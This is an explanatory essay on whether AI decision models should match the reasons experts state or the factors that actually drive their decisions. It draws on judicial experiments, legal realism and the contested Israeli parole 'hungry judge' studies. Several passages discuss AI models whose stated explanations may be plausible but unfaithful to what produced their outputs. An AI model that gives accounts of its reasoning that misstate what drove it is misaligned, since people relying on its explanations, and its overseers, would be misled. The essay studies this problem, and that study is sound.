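# Should AI models match the reasons human experts give or the factors that actually move them?

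## The two things a model could be asked to match

Companies, courts and researchers are trying out AI models on decisions that trained experts usually make, such as whether to affirm a conviction or grant a loan. They often want the model to "reason like an expert", which could mean matching the reasons experts give or the factors that actually move their decisions. The two can differ, so a developer has to choose one of them or some other standard. The problem is easiest to see with judges, because they write their reasons down.

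In an experiment, US federal judges decided a mock appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the crime requires help "specifically directed" at the atrocities or whether knowing help is enough. The experimenters varied both the precedent and the defendant, who was likeable in some versions and unpleasant in others. One judge, who had the likeable defendant, voted to acquit and credited an earlier ruling, which, in words reproduced in the study's *Online Appendix*, "directs that the answer be yes". But *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' votes, while the defendant had a large one.

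So the study suggests that sympathy partly drove decisions that the judges attributed to law. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because it compares groups, and this particular judge may have followed the precedent exactly as written. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, however, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence of a sympathy effect.

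### Stated reasons and actual drivers

*Stated reasons* are the reasons a decision maker gives for a decision, whether in an opinion, an interview or a ranking of factors. *Actual drivers* are the features of a case or its setting that would change the decision if they were different. An *extralegal factor* is a feature that the governing law gives no weight, such as a party's likeability. The *target* is the standard that people compare a model's reasoning against or train it to match. A fact can be both a stated reason and an actual driver, and presumably many are.

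The definition of a driver follows a common test for causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes Cook and Campbell's textbook on experiments: "by varying one factor I can make another vary." One can test whether likeability drives a verdict by changing the likeability, holding the rest of the case fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

This is hard to do with people because a judge who has already decided an appeal can't consider it again as if for the first time. Experimenters instead give different versions to different judges at random and compare the groups. Holding everything else fixed is also hard. In the war crimes appeal, the likeable general was a Croat and the unpleasant one a Serb, so a difference in the judges' rulings could come from manner, nationality or both. Court records are even harder to interpret. If clients of expensive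 lawyers win more often, the lawyers may be the cause, or they may take stronger cases.

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person who acts, and reasons that explain what the person did. Its example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. If she cites obesity in public, her stated reason favours the tax but did not motivate her.

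A judicial opinion can also be read in two ways, as an argument that the result is lawful or as a report of how the judge reached it. The argument may be sound even if the report is wrong. Some factors that influence decisions could never be anyone's motivating reason. For example, tiredness may change a judge's decision, but no judge counts it as a reason for affirming.

### Where the choice of target comes up

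A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write at length. It learns from billions of documents, including legal texts, according to an article in Lawfare. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers or ratings of answers.

Training data partly determines what a model matches, even before anyone considers which target to choose. Judges' published opinions give their stated reasons but leave out whatever else moved them, so a model trained on many opinions learns mostly from stated reasons. In an April 2026 lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, law professor Eric Posner calls what models learn from such texts the "official story" of law. A developer could instead train a model on a table of past cases that lists the facts and result of each. This pulls the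 model toward whatever drove the results, including factors no judge ever wrote down.

The same choice arises when someone grades the model's reasoning, because the grader needs an answer key. The key could be the text of the court's opinion or a statistical summary of how the court has decided. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) lists three possible targets for an organization that hands decisions to a model: its historical practice, its stated ethical commitments and current regulatory standards. It notes that these may conflict. Regulatory standards are a third kind of target, because they are neither the reasons the organization's staff give nor the factors that move them.

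When a user asks a model why it recommended affirming a conviction, the model's explanation might be the best legal case for the recommendation or an account of what produced it. The two can look identical. Posner worries that with AI judges, "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

### Matching outcomes, weights or words

Suppose the developer has settled on an expert to match. There is still the matter of what counts as a match.

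The simplest test is whether the model reaches the same outcomes as people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) applies this test to the legal standard of reasonableness, measuring how closely models' judgments of what is reasonable match people's. Outcomes are relatively easy to collect and compare, but they don't show how the model reached them.

A more demanding test compares how the model and its target weight cues. A *cue* is one piece of information about a case that may affect the decision, and a *decision policy* is the set of weights that best describes how a decision maker's choices vary with the cues. *Process alignment* is how closely the model's decision policy resembles the target's, and Weller and Barkett measure it with a score.

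Agreement on outcomes is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank has 100 loan files, and in 95 of them the applicant has either both a long job history and citizenship or neither. A loan officer who uses only job history and a model that uses only citizenship will agree on those 95 files. The model will have a high accuracy of 95%, even though changing only the citizenship line in any file would change its decision but not the officer's.

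Fitted weights cover only the cues that researchers thought to record. They also summarize a pattern in past decisions, which is weaker evidence of what moves experts than an experiment that changes one cue at a time.

The last kind of match is in the stated justification, where the model cites the same precedent as the judge and argues from it in the same way. Language models are good at this, and Posner notes that their opinions can be hard to tell from human ones. But this test gives the weakest evidence of how the model reaches its decisions, because a model can cite all the right cues while its decisions depend on others. An auditor who read only the opinions would pass such a model.

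### Four things that can come apart

Comparing a model with an expert therefore involves four things: the reasons the expert gives, the factors that actually move the expert, and the same two for the model. Any two of these can differ.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of what the experiment had found with judges. The factors that moved GPT-4o therefore resembled the judges' stated reasons but not the factors that moved the judges, so whether it matched the experts depends on which of the two is the target. Posner and Saran tried without success to prompt the model into behaving more like the judges, but a developer who wanted decisions to follow the judges' stated reasons would not have needed to change the model.

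A model's explanation of its decision can also differ from what produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it names what drove the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation may still miss the computations that influenced the answer. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which can give different results.

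*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one such test, which is closely related to the definition of a driver. Under this test, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model's stated reason for its vote is precedent, the observer should expect a different precedent to change the vote, and can check whether it does. This is far easier with a model than with a judge, because a model can decide the same case again with no memory of the first time.

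By that test, the paper finds that models' explanations of themselves do help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. It also warns that prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce different answers from a model, which makes it hard to hold the rest fixed when testing models too.

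A model that copied the judges in the experiment in every respect would also have to copy the gap between the reasons they gave and what moved them. The defendant would sway its votes, but its opinions would discuss precedent and so misstate why it voted as it did.

### Why a gap need not be a lie

A mismatch between an opinion and a driver is sometimes due to dishonesty, but it can also have several other causes.

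People can be wrong about what they believe and how they decide. Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, describes judges who are candid without being introspective. They never offer a reason that they know does not persuade them, but they may hold inaccurate beliefs about how they decide. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, says of speakers in general that someone who misreports a belief because she is mistaken about what she "really" believes is not insincere.

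Researchers disagree about how common such mistakes are. A well-known line of psychology, going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, holds that people are largely unaware of what shapes their choices. But Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people choosing between rental homes or films were often quite accurate about the weights they had used. Parents choosing schools did worse in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, where the weights they reported only loosely matched a second measure of the same weights. None of these people were judges deciding appeals, so poor self-knowledge is only a possible explanation of the judges' gap.

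Experts may also be unable to explain what they know. Weller and Barkett stress that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it lies in practice and professional judgment and is hard to put into words. An experienced loan officer might sense that something is wrong with an application and then cite the closest item on the form. The officer is not deliberately hiding anything, but the cited item is a poor guide to what prompted the suspicion.

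Other gaps between stated and actual reasons are deliberate. Schwartzman, who defends a duty of sincerity, lists critics' reasons for letting judges depart from it or say less than they think. Some are matters of tact, such as keeping relations on a court civil. Others are strategic, such as winning a colleague's vote, getting the public to comply with a controversial judgment, or protecting the standing of the courts.

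Sincerity means believing what one says, while candor also requires some disclosure. Schwartzman imagines a judge on a panel of three who thinks that either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide the case. Suppose the judge's colleagues accept only one of them, and the judge writes an opinion that gives only that one. Every sentence in it is sincere, but a reader, or a model trained on it, would still get an incomplete picture of why the judge voted that way. A judge who signed on to a reason they thought false, to keep the panel together, would be insincere.

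### Why a driver need not be a bias

An unstated factor that moves an expert's judgment need not be a prejudice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) illustrates this with predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. An algorithm's prediction is a function of recorded facts, f(X), where X includes age, charges and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is case details missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or the effect of a defendant's demeanour when it has little bearing on the risk.

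A researcher who has only X cannot distinguish U, which may be information that the algorithm lacks, from ε, which is error. Both appear as decisions that the recorded facts fail to explain. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of criminal-court decisions in Harris County, Texas, that simple models could not explain. It traced every one to an error in the data or forms, to charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or to a detail that the judge had mentioned. This is decent evidence against treating unexplained decisions as biased, but weaker evidence about what moved the judges, because a detail that a judge mentioned is itself a stated reason.

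Calling a factor "extralegal" also doesn't mean it is improper in general, because the label depends on the legal question. Both sides in the war crimes appeal brought up the defendant's regret or lack of it, which has no bearing on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. But many legal systems let judges consider remorse at sentencing.

Still, some of the factors that move experts are clearly troubling. Weller and Barkett fitted weights to historical German credit decisions and found that a combined entry for personal status and sex carried about as much weight as housing. Employment and loan size also mattered. A developer who trains a model to match everything that moved the lenders is teaching it both sound credit judgment and possible discrimination, and can't tell from the weights alone which is which.

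## Legal realism and the claim that opinions do not show how cases are decided

In the 1920s and 1930s, long before experiments tested these claims, a loose group of American lawyers argued that legal rules alone do not explain judges' decisions, and that opinions often justify results reached on other grounds. This view is called *legal realism*. The realists were attacking *legal formalism*, the view that judges decide, or should decide, by applying legal rules to facts.

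*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) illustrates formalism with a missed deadline. A statute gives parties 15 days to appeal and makes no exceptions, and one party files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge dismisses the appeal. A less formalist judge accepts it, citing the purpose of the deadline or the right of access to a court. Both judges give legal reasons, and both could be sincere. The realists asked whether reasons like these lead judges to their rulings or whether judges find the reasons afterwards.

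### Law as prediction

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, gave the realists their starting point in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He said that by "the law" he meant predictions of what courts will do and nothing grander. He noted that a lawyer leaves out that a client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would rule the same way whatever the client wore. By the same test, a fact actually moves a decision if changing it would change the ruling. Anyone who wants to predict courts needs to know which facts do so, whether or not judges ever mention them.

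Holmes doubted that judges mention all the factors that lead them to a decision. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote. A judge can always read an unwritten condition into a contract and then reason correctly from it, but the reasoning doesn't explain why the judge read the condition in. Holmes thought judges did so because of beliefs about policy or a community's practices, which they often hold without being aware of them.

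The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that prediction is not a judge's job. A lawyer advising a client wants a forecast, but a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to forecast their own ruling. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sees less difference between Hart's view and the prediction view. The reviewer argues that, on Hart's account, a judge who calls the US Constitution law presupposes that officials treat it as law, which amounts to a prediction about officials. Hart's objection still matters for what a model should match, because a model that forecasts rulings for a litigant should use every factor it can find that moves judges, while a model that helps a judge decide should use only the factors that ought to count.

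### The judge's hunch

Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, described in *The Judgment Intuitive* how he decided cases. He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In difficult ones, he read everything both sides had filed, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, an intuitive flash that connected the question to a decision. He then looked for legal categories that would support the result. He called the opinion the "apologia" for the decision and insisted that the two were different.

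One of Hutcheson's examples is a patent case in which the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or just a mechanical improvement. He announced from the bench that he would wait for a hunch, which delighted one lawyer and made the other look impatient. When the hunch came, he ruled that the device was an invention and that the other side had infringed the patent. He then wrote an opinion so full of legal reasoning that it satisfied the impatient lawyer too. Someone who read only the opinion would presumably have thought that the reasoning led to the ruling.

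In ship collision cases, where each crew swears that the other ship was at fault, Hutcheson replayed the collision in his head from the testimony until a version came to him that fit the evidence. A hunch of that kind is a hypothesis rather than a whim, and he checked it. He also describes colleagues whose judgments were sound but whose opinions were poor, so that higher courts upheld their rulings but hardly ever for the reasons they gave. Whatever drove those judges' decisions was better than the reasons they wrote down, so a model that copied the reasons would have copied the weaker part of their work.

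Other writers on judging make similar points. Benjamin Cardozo, another judge, says near the start of *The Nature of the Judicial Process* that he has little hope of stating a formula for how he decides, even for his own use. Ralli's *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (2025) treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides a good judge to the right path.

Hutcheson's article is one judge's report about his own mind, though. He says that once he has decided a case, how he got there is often "wholly lost to view". If so, his claim that the hunch came first is also a reconstruction, and it deserves some of the doubt he casts on opinions. The article also complicates the idea of matching an expert's stated reasons, because Hutcheson explained the patent decision one way in his opinion and another way in his article, and both explanations are stated reasons.

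### The argument from indeterminacy

Anecdotes about hunches don't show that judges in general work this way. The realists had a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. In many disputes the accepted legal materials, meaning statutes, precedents and the techniques for reading them, support more than one result.
2. Materials that support both results cannot by themselves explain why the judge reached one of them.
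3. So something else helps to explain it.

Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, defended the first step in "Some Realism about Realism" (1931). He argued that in any case doubtful enough to be worth litigating, a judge can find at least two respectable legal premises that point in opposite directions. Judges can confine a precedent to its own facts if they dislike it or treat it as a rule for a whole class of cases if they like it, and lawyers accept both as proper technique.

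Jerome Frank (1949, first published 1930) retells a study in *Law and the Modern Mind* that illustrates the argument. A speeding drunk driver runs someone over, injures them badly and is charged with assault with intent to kill. Courts in some states, including Iowa, held that this crime requires an actual purpose to kill, while courts in others, including Georgia, held that recklessness was enough. As statements about intent, the opinions contradict each other. But the penalty for reckless driving was light in Georgia and stiff in Iowa, so the courts could punish drunk drivers about equally in both states by stretching the assault charge only in Georgia. Frank concludes that the judges started from the punishment they wanted.

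A model trained on those opinions would learn two incompatible definitions of intent, while one trained on facts, penalties and sentences could learn the single pattern that covers both states. However, that pattern is only a correlation across a handful of states, and ordinary legal reasoning could also explain it. Judges often interpret one statute in light of others, and a Georgia judge who noticed how lightly the state punished reckless driving may have been doing that, in which case the hidden factor would be a legal reason that nobody wrote down.

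The move from the first step to the second also needs care. Brian Leiter, a philosopher who has done much to revive interest in the realists, distinguishes the claim that legal reasons fail to *justify* a single result from the claim that they fail to *explain* the result the judge reached. Law that leaves two results open may still explain much of the decision, because it has ruled out all the others. For example, if the law allows any sentence between three and five years, it helps explain why the judge did not impose forty.

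Even if the law has exactly one right answer to every question, judges might reach their answers by some other route. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, defends a version of realism along these lines. It accepts that the law has no gaps and that judges do not make it, and Etchemendy argues that the realists could have justified most of their programme on that basis. So showing that the law is more determinate than Llewellyn thought does not show that opinions report what moved the judge.

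### Personality or situation

Leiter divides the realists into two wings by what they thought helps decide cases besides legal rules. Frank stressed the individual judge's personality, while Llewellyn stressed judges' largely shared responses to types of fact.

For Frank the key question was what produces a judge's hunches. He counted legal rules among the causes, and he allowed that judges also use rules to check their hunches. But he thought private reactions often mattered more than rules, and even more than politics or economic outlook. A judge might have good or bad memories of blonde women, men with beards, Southerners or plumbers, or of someone with a particular cough. Frank thought these reactions had the most influence when a trial judge was deciding which witness to believe. An appeal court can rarely correct the resulting errors, because it has only a printed record and usually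 adopts the trial court's version of the facts.

His best numbers come from a survey of New York City magistrates between 1914 and 1916. One magistrate heard 546 people charged with intoxication and discharged one of them. Another heard 673 and found 531 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, individual magistrates discharged anywhere from 4.5% to 79% of defendants. The figures so embarrassed the court that it stopped publishing the comparison.

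Differences that large are hard to explain by the cases alone, but the cases may explain some of them. Unless defendants were assigned to magistrates at random, one magistrate may have seen more people who really were drunk. Even a fair comparison would show only that the magistrates differed, not why. They could have disagreed about the purpose of the law against public drunkenness, which is a different kind of reason from disliking someone's cough.

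Frank also limited his claim in ways readers often miss. In a preface he added in the 1940s, he wrote that able lawyers correctly guess most rulings, including those of the higher courts, when the facts are undisputed, but that nobody can predict which facts a trial judge or jury will find. A judge working from an agreed written record has no witnesses to like or dislike, so Frank's theory gives less reason to expect the judge's personality to matter in such cases.

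Llewellyn mostly studied those higher courts, and he found order in them. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he described *situation sense*, an experienced judge's grasp of what kind of dispute lies behind the facts and what outcome would be fair and workable for that kind. He also listed fourteen "steadying factors" that make appeals fairly predictable, including shared training, legal doctrine and the need to decide as a group.

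In 1928 Herman Oliphant, another realist, studied cases in which courts seemed to contradict themselves about whether to enforce promises not to compete. He compared the facts of the cases instead of the opinions and found that courts tended to enforce the promise when someone had sold a business and agreed not to open a rival one, and to refuse when an employee had promised not to compete after leaving a job. That distinction makes commercial sense, since the buyer has paid for the customers and the employee may have no other trade. The judges were apparently responding to it even though their opinions didn't state it.

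When choosing what a model should match, the disagreement between Frank and Llewellyn matters more than the claim they share. If Llewellyn is right, the unstated factors are regular, so a model can learn them from past decisions, and they may be the expertise the developer wants. If Frank is right, the factors differ from judge to judge, and there may be no common way of deciding for the model to match. For example, if one judge on a court of 20 distrusts witnesses who fidget, a model trained on the whole court's decisions will give fidgeting almost no weight, while a model trained only on that judge's decisions will learn to discount their testimony.

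Regularity doesn't prove expertise, though, because judges from similar backgrounds can share a prejudice, which will look just like situation sense in a table of past decisions. An individual quirk may also be a strength, if one judge is better than the others at spotting a liar. Most courts probably have a mix of expertise, shared prejudice and individual quirks. Llewellyn seems to have thought so, since *The Theory of Rules*, published long after his death, explains the gap between rules and practice by conventions, professional skills and idiosyncrasies.

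### Finding a result and defending it

A common reply to the realists is that none of this discredits opinions. Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that they had confused *discovery*, how a judge comes upon a result, with *justification*, how the judge shows that the result is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it only by the experiments. Similarly, a judge may start from a hunch but announce the result only if an acceptable legal rule supports it.

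Wasserstrom's distinction defends the opinion as an argument for the decision but not as a report of how the judge reached it, and the realists were mainly attacking the report. It does point, though, to an influence of the law that talk of hunches tends to hide. Frank himself says that people who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion will give it up and try another, unless they are arbitrary or mad. If judges do that, the law is an actual driver of the decision even when the hunch comes first, because a different precedent would have forced the judge to drop the hunch.

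Hart compared judges to chess players, who follow the rules without reciting them. An experienced player moves a bishop diagonally by habit, but would have a different habit if the rule were different. Some judges may, as the realists say, pick a rule for show after deciding, but Hart thought far more either try to follow the rules or have absorbed them so well that their intuitions already fit.

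How much the law drives decisions in this way depends on how often it stops a judge, and we can't work that out from theory. Frank quotes a letter in which James Kent, an eminent American judge of a century earlier, gave a rough estimate for himself. Kent wrote that he first worked out where justice lay and only then searched the authorities. A technical rule might "once in a while" embarrass him, but he almost always found principles that suited his view. The war crimes experiment suggests that precedent did little to constrain the judges there either.

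Kent's letter also shows that the realists' discovery was not new. In *Beyond the Formalist-Realist Divide* (2010), Brian Tamanaha argues that later critics largely invented the age of formalism that the realists supposedly overthrew. He shows that judges and lawyers of the late nineteenth century wrote openly about gaps in the law and the influence of a judge's own views. If he is right, the profession never had a single official account of how judges decide. A developer who asks judges about their method in general, rather than about one case, should expect some to answer as Hutcheson did.

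### Easy cases and hard ones

Hart's main reply to what he called rule-scepticism was that most legal rules have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but whether it covers roller skates is open to argument. Hart agreed with the realists that judges have to make choices in the doubtful cases, but he thought the realists were wrong to generalize from those cases to all of law.

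Some judges say the same from experience. Harry Edwards, a longtime judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, has insisted that law, not the judges' politics, decides most of that court's cases. Like Hutcheson's article, this is a judge's report about judging, so it is no stronger as evidence. Edwards's view also conflicts less with the realists' than it seems to, because Hutcheson reserved the hunch for difficult cases and Llewellyn's claim about contradictory premises covered only cases doubtful enough to litigate.

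The disputes that reach the higher courts are unusually doubtful, because people rarely pay to appeal a case they are sure to lose, and when the law is clear they tend to settle or never sue. Many of the opinions that the realists studied came from those courts. A theory drawn from such cases will understate how much law matters across all disputes, but it may still be accurate about the cases in which anyone would want a judge's opinion, or a model's.

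The selection of cases also affects what a model learns. In an easy case, the stated reason is probably also the actual one, for instance that the deadline had passed, so a developer can match both at once. The choice of target matters mainly in contested cases, which are overrepresented in published appeal decisions. Frank would add that a case with a clear rule can still be hard, because in almost any lawsuit one side can dispute the facts, and the result then depends on whom the judge believes.

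### What a reader can learn from opinions

Some realists hoped to discover what actually moved judges by reading their opinions more cleverly. Theodore Schroeder, a lawyer interested in psychoanalysis, believed that a judge's every choice of argument or phrase revealed an unconscious motive, so that each opinion amounted to a confession. Frank admired the attempt but thought it far too hopeful. He wanted judges to examine themselves instead, and perhaps to note in their opinions the background factors that had swayed them, which would work only if they could identify those factors.

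Koref and colleagues counted the arguments that courts put in writing, which is a more modest and more reliable approach. Scholars and politicians have long described the courts of Central and Eastern Europe as rigidly formalist, mostly based on anecdotes. Law students read 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts and marked every paragraph for eight types of argument, with at least two people coding each decision. Arguments from the wording of a statute made up only 5.7% of the total. Arguments from earlier cases made up 37.4%, and those from legal principles or a law's purpose together made up about a third.

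This counts against the view that Czech judges follow the text slavishly, but the result depends on how one measures formalism. When the coders labelled each decision as a whole, they called 64% of the Supreme Court's decisions and 50% of the Supreme Administrative Court's formalistic. The low figure for arguments from wording is partly explained by the fact that a decision did not count if it cited a statute without discussing its words. The coders also disagreed a lot about which paragraphs argued from wording. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.67, they scored 0.54 in the first part of the work and 0.28 in the second. Koref and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of the legal concepts, since most of the disagreements were reasonable.

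Even perfect coding would measure only stated reasons. If the court dismisses the appeal filed on day 16 as late, a coder will probably mark the decision as formalistic, whether the deadline settled the matter or the judges thought the appeal hopeless and were glad of a quick way to end it. Koref and colleagues have trained language models to do the labelling and are applying them to about 300,000 Czech decisions. That should give a much better picture of how Czech courts justify their rulings, but it can't show what moved the judges. It would be useful to a developer who wants a model to write like those courts.

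The studies of drunk drivers and of promises not to compete got further because in each, a scholar compared the results of many cases with facts the opinions had passed over and looked for a pattern. The same method works on thousands of cases at a time, and some people who build models to predict rulings have claimed that their results support the realists. But a pattern in past rulings can have more than one cause, as the magistrates' figures show.

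## What court records show about factors outside the law

Jerome Frank had counts from one city's magistrates. Researchers now have hundreds of thousands of rulings, with dates, judges' names and some facts about each case. They have searched these records for the influence of factors that no judge would mention in an opinion, such as meals, football results and the weather. The studies pick something that varies by accident, such as a case's place in the day's schedule, and check whether rulings vary with it. This works only if the variation is in fact accidental. If stronger cases tend to be heard first, early cases will do better even if the judge's hunger or fatigue has no effect.

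In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed experiments and studies of court records and concluded that several factors outside the law influence judges. Some of the individual findings hold up better than others, and the most famous is also one of the most disputed.

### The meal-break study

People mock legal realism as the claim that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) tested something close to that with 1,112 rulings from two Israeli parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Eight experienced judges made the rulings over 50 days. Each sat with a criminologist and a social worker, heard 14 to 35 cases a day, and spent about six minutes on each case. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their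 terms, such as removal of a tracking device.

The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which split the day into three sessions. They ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. The rate fell to almost zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. Each of the eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of sessions than at the end. The pattern remained after adjustment for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

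Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that the cause was mental depletion. On this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource and leaves people inclined to take the easy option. Refusing did seem easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings took 7.4. But the researchers did not measure tiredness, and they could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood caused the recovery.

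The researchers also asked 16 judges, criminologists and social workers from parole boards how rulings varied with the order of cases. Fifteen said that order made no difference, and nobody picked the description that matched the data. When board members rated possible influences on a seven-point scale, they rated rehabilitation programmes, previous prison terms, severity and time served highest. Only the first two had a consistent effect on the rulings. If the analysis is right, the factors board members named left out case order, which had a strong effect, and included severity and time served, which had little.

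### Whether the order of cases was random

According to Danziger and colleagues, the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, and the judges knew nothing about the next case when they called a break. If this account is right, prisoners heard early and late should have had equally good cases on average.

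Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a reply in the same journal. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within a session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. By their figures, quoted in Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), prisoners without lawyers made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The success rate would therefore fall during each session and recover after each break even if the judges never got tired. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first, which would make the fall steeper.

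Their figures also limit how much of the drop this explanation can account for. If prisoners with lawyers took all the early places and prisoners without lawyers took all the late ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%. That is 20 points, while the reported drop was about 65. Lawyers' choices about their own clients might add to the drop, but probably not the remaining 45 points.

Danziger and colleagues answered that they had added legal representation to their analysis and that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. They said that one lawyer rarely represented several prisoners and that case order didn't depend on the prison, although they had prison data for only five of the 50 days. Chatziathanasiou objects that they did not report whether the effect shrank. An effect can remain statistically significant after an adjustment even if it becomes much smaller.

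### A tireless judge with a time limit

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that much of the pattern could arise even with cases in random order and a judge who makes no mistakes. He simulated 10,000 cases in which, as in the real data, 36% of rulings were favourable and those rulings took longer. The simulated judge worked for up to an hour at a time. If the next case would run over the limit, the judge took a break first and heard that case immediately afterwards.

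In this simulation, the rate of favourable rulings fell sharply towards the end of each session. The judge had time for almost any case with 15 minutes left, but with five minutes left she had time for only 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones. Of 100 waiting cases, 36 would be favourable and 64 unfavourable, so she would have time for about 4 favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones. Only about 13% of the cases she could hear would therefore be favourable, even though she decided every case correctly. The cases she put off were more often favourable than usual, so they raised the rate at the start of the next session.

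This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no details in advance, but Glöckner thinks a rough cue, such as the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer, might be enough.

Glöckner also found a problem that doesn't depend on judges' foresight. Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their main graph because few sessions ran that long. If a judge stops once a case has gone over the limit, that last case is more likely than usual to be long, and therefore favourable. Leaving out the last cases then removes favourable rulings from the part of the session where the rate seems to collapse. Glöckner combined this effect with a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the one before and got a drop of about 15 points.

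He estimated that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. It does not explain why the real judges started at 65% when the simulated judge started at about 45%. It also does not easily explain the high rate first thing in the morning, since judges were unlikely to carry cases over from another day.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to almost two standard deviations. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people as strongly as the parole data imply, society would be in minor chaos every day just before noon. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion with 2,142 participants, they found an effect close to zero. These objections are strong against depletion as the cause but weaker against the claim that order mattered somewhat, because order could matter for other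 reasons.

### New data from the same setting

Two of the original researchers later helped analyse newly collected rulings from the same parole system. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and, unlike the original study, includes the ends of sessions. The release rate fell from about 60% to around 30% as a session went on. After adjustments, each place further back in the session reduced a prisoner's chance of release by about 1.4 percentage points.

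The new data support part of Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's account. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, and those with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. But the parole rate fell for prisoners both with and without lawyers, so the drop in the share who had lawyers can't fully explain the decline.

Meier and colleagues tested Glöckner's account as well. It predicts longer cases at the start of sessions, but case length barely changed with position in the session. It also predicts that the effect would nearly disappear without the first few or last few cases of each session. Removing those cases made the effect smaller, but it remained sizeable.

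This is the best evidence that order affected the rulings, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the famous one. Chatziathanasiou's 2022 conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect now looks too strong, at least if the term covers any effect of order. There is still no evidence that hunger is the cause.

The biggest remaining problem is that nobody seems sure how the order of cases was set. The 2011 paper says it followed the lawyers' arrival. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said it depended on the prison and on whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. About 60% of the prisoners in their data had no lawyer, so lawyers' arrival can't have determined the order for everyone. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the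 researchers had to promise the courts not to share the data.

An order effect would also affect a model trained on these rulings. If the training table has no column for a case's position in the day's schedule, the model can't learn to be harsher before lunch. It will instead learn the average release rate for each type of prisoner across the whole day. That average includes any refusals that fatigue caused, so the model would be a little too harsh all day.

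### Football, heat and the previous case

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, examined juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. They found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. Above the Law's *Football Is a Matter of Life and Limb in the South* (2016) puts the sample at 8,200 sentences and 207 judges.

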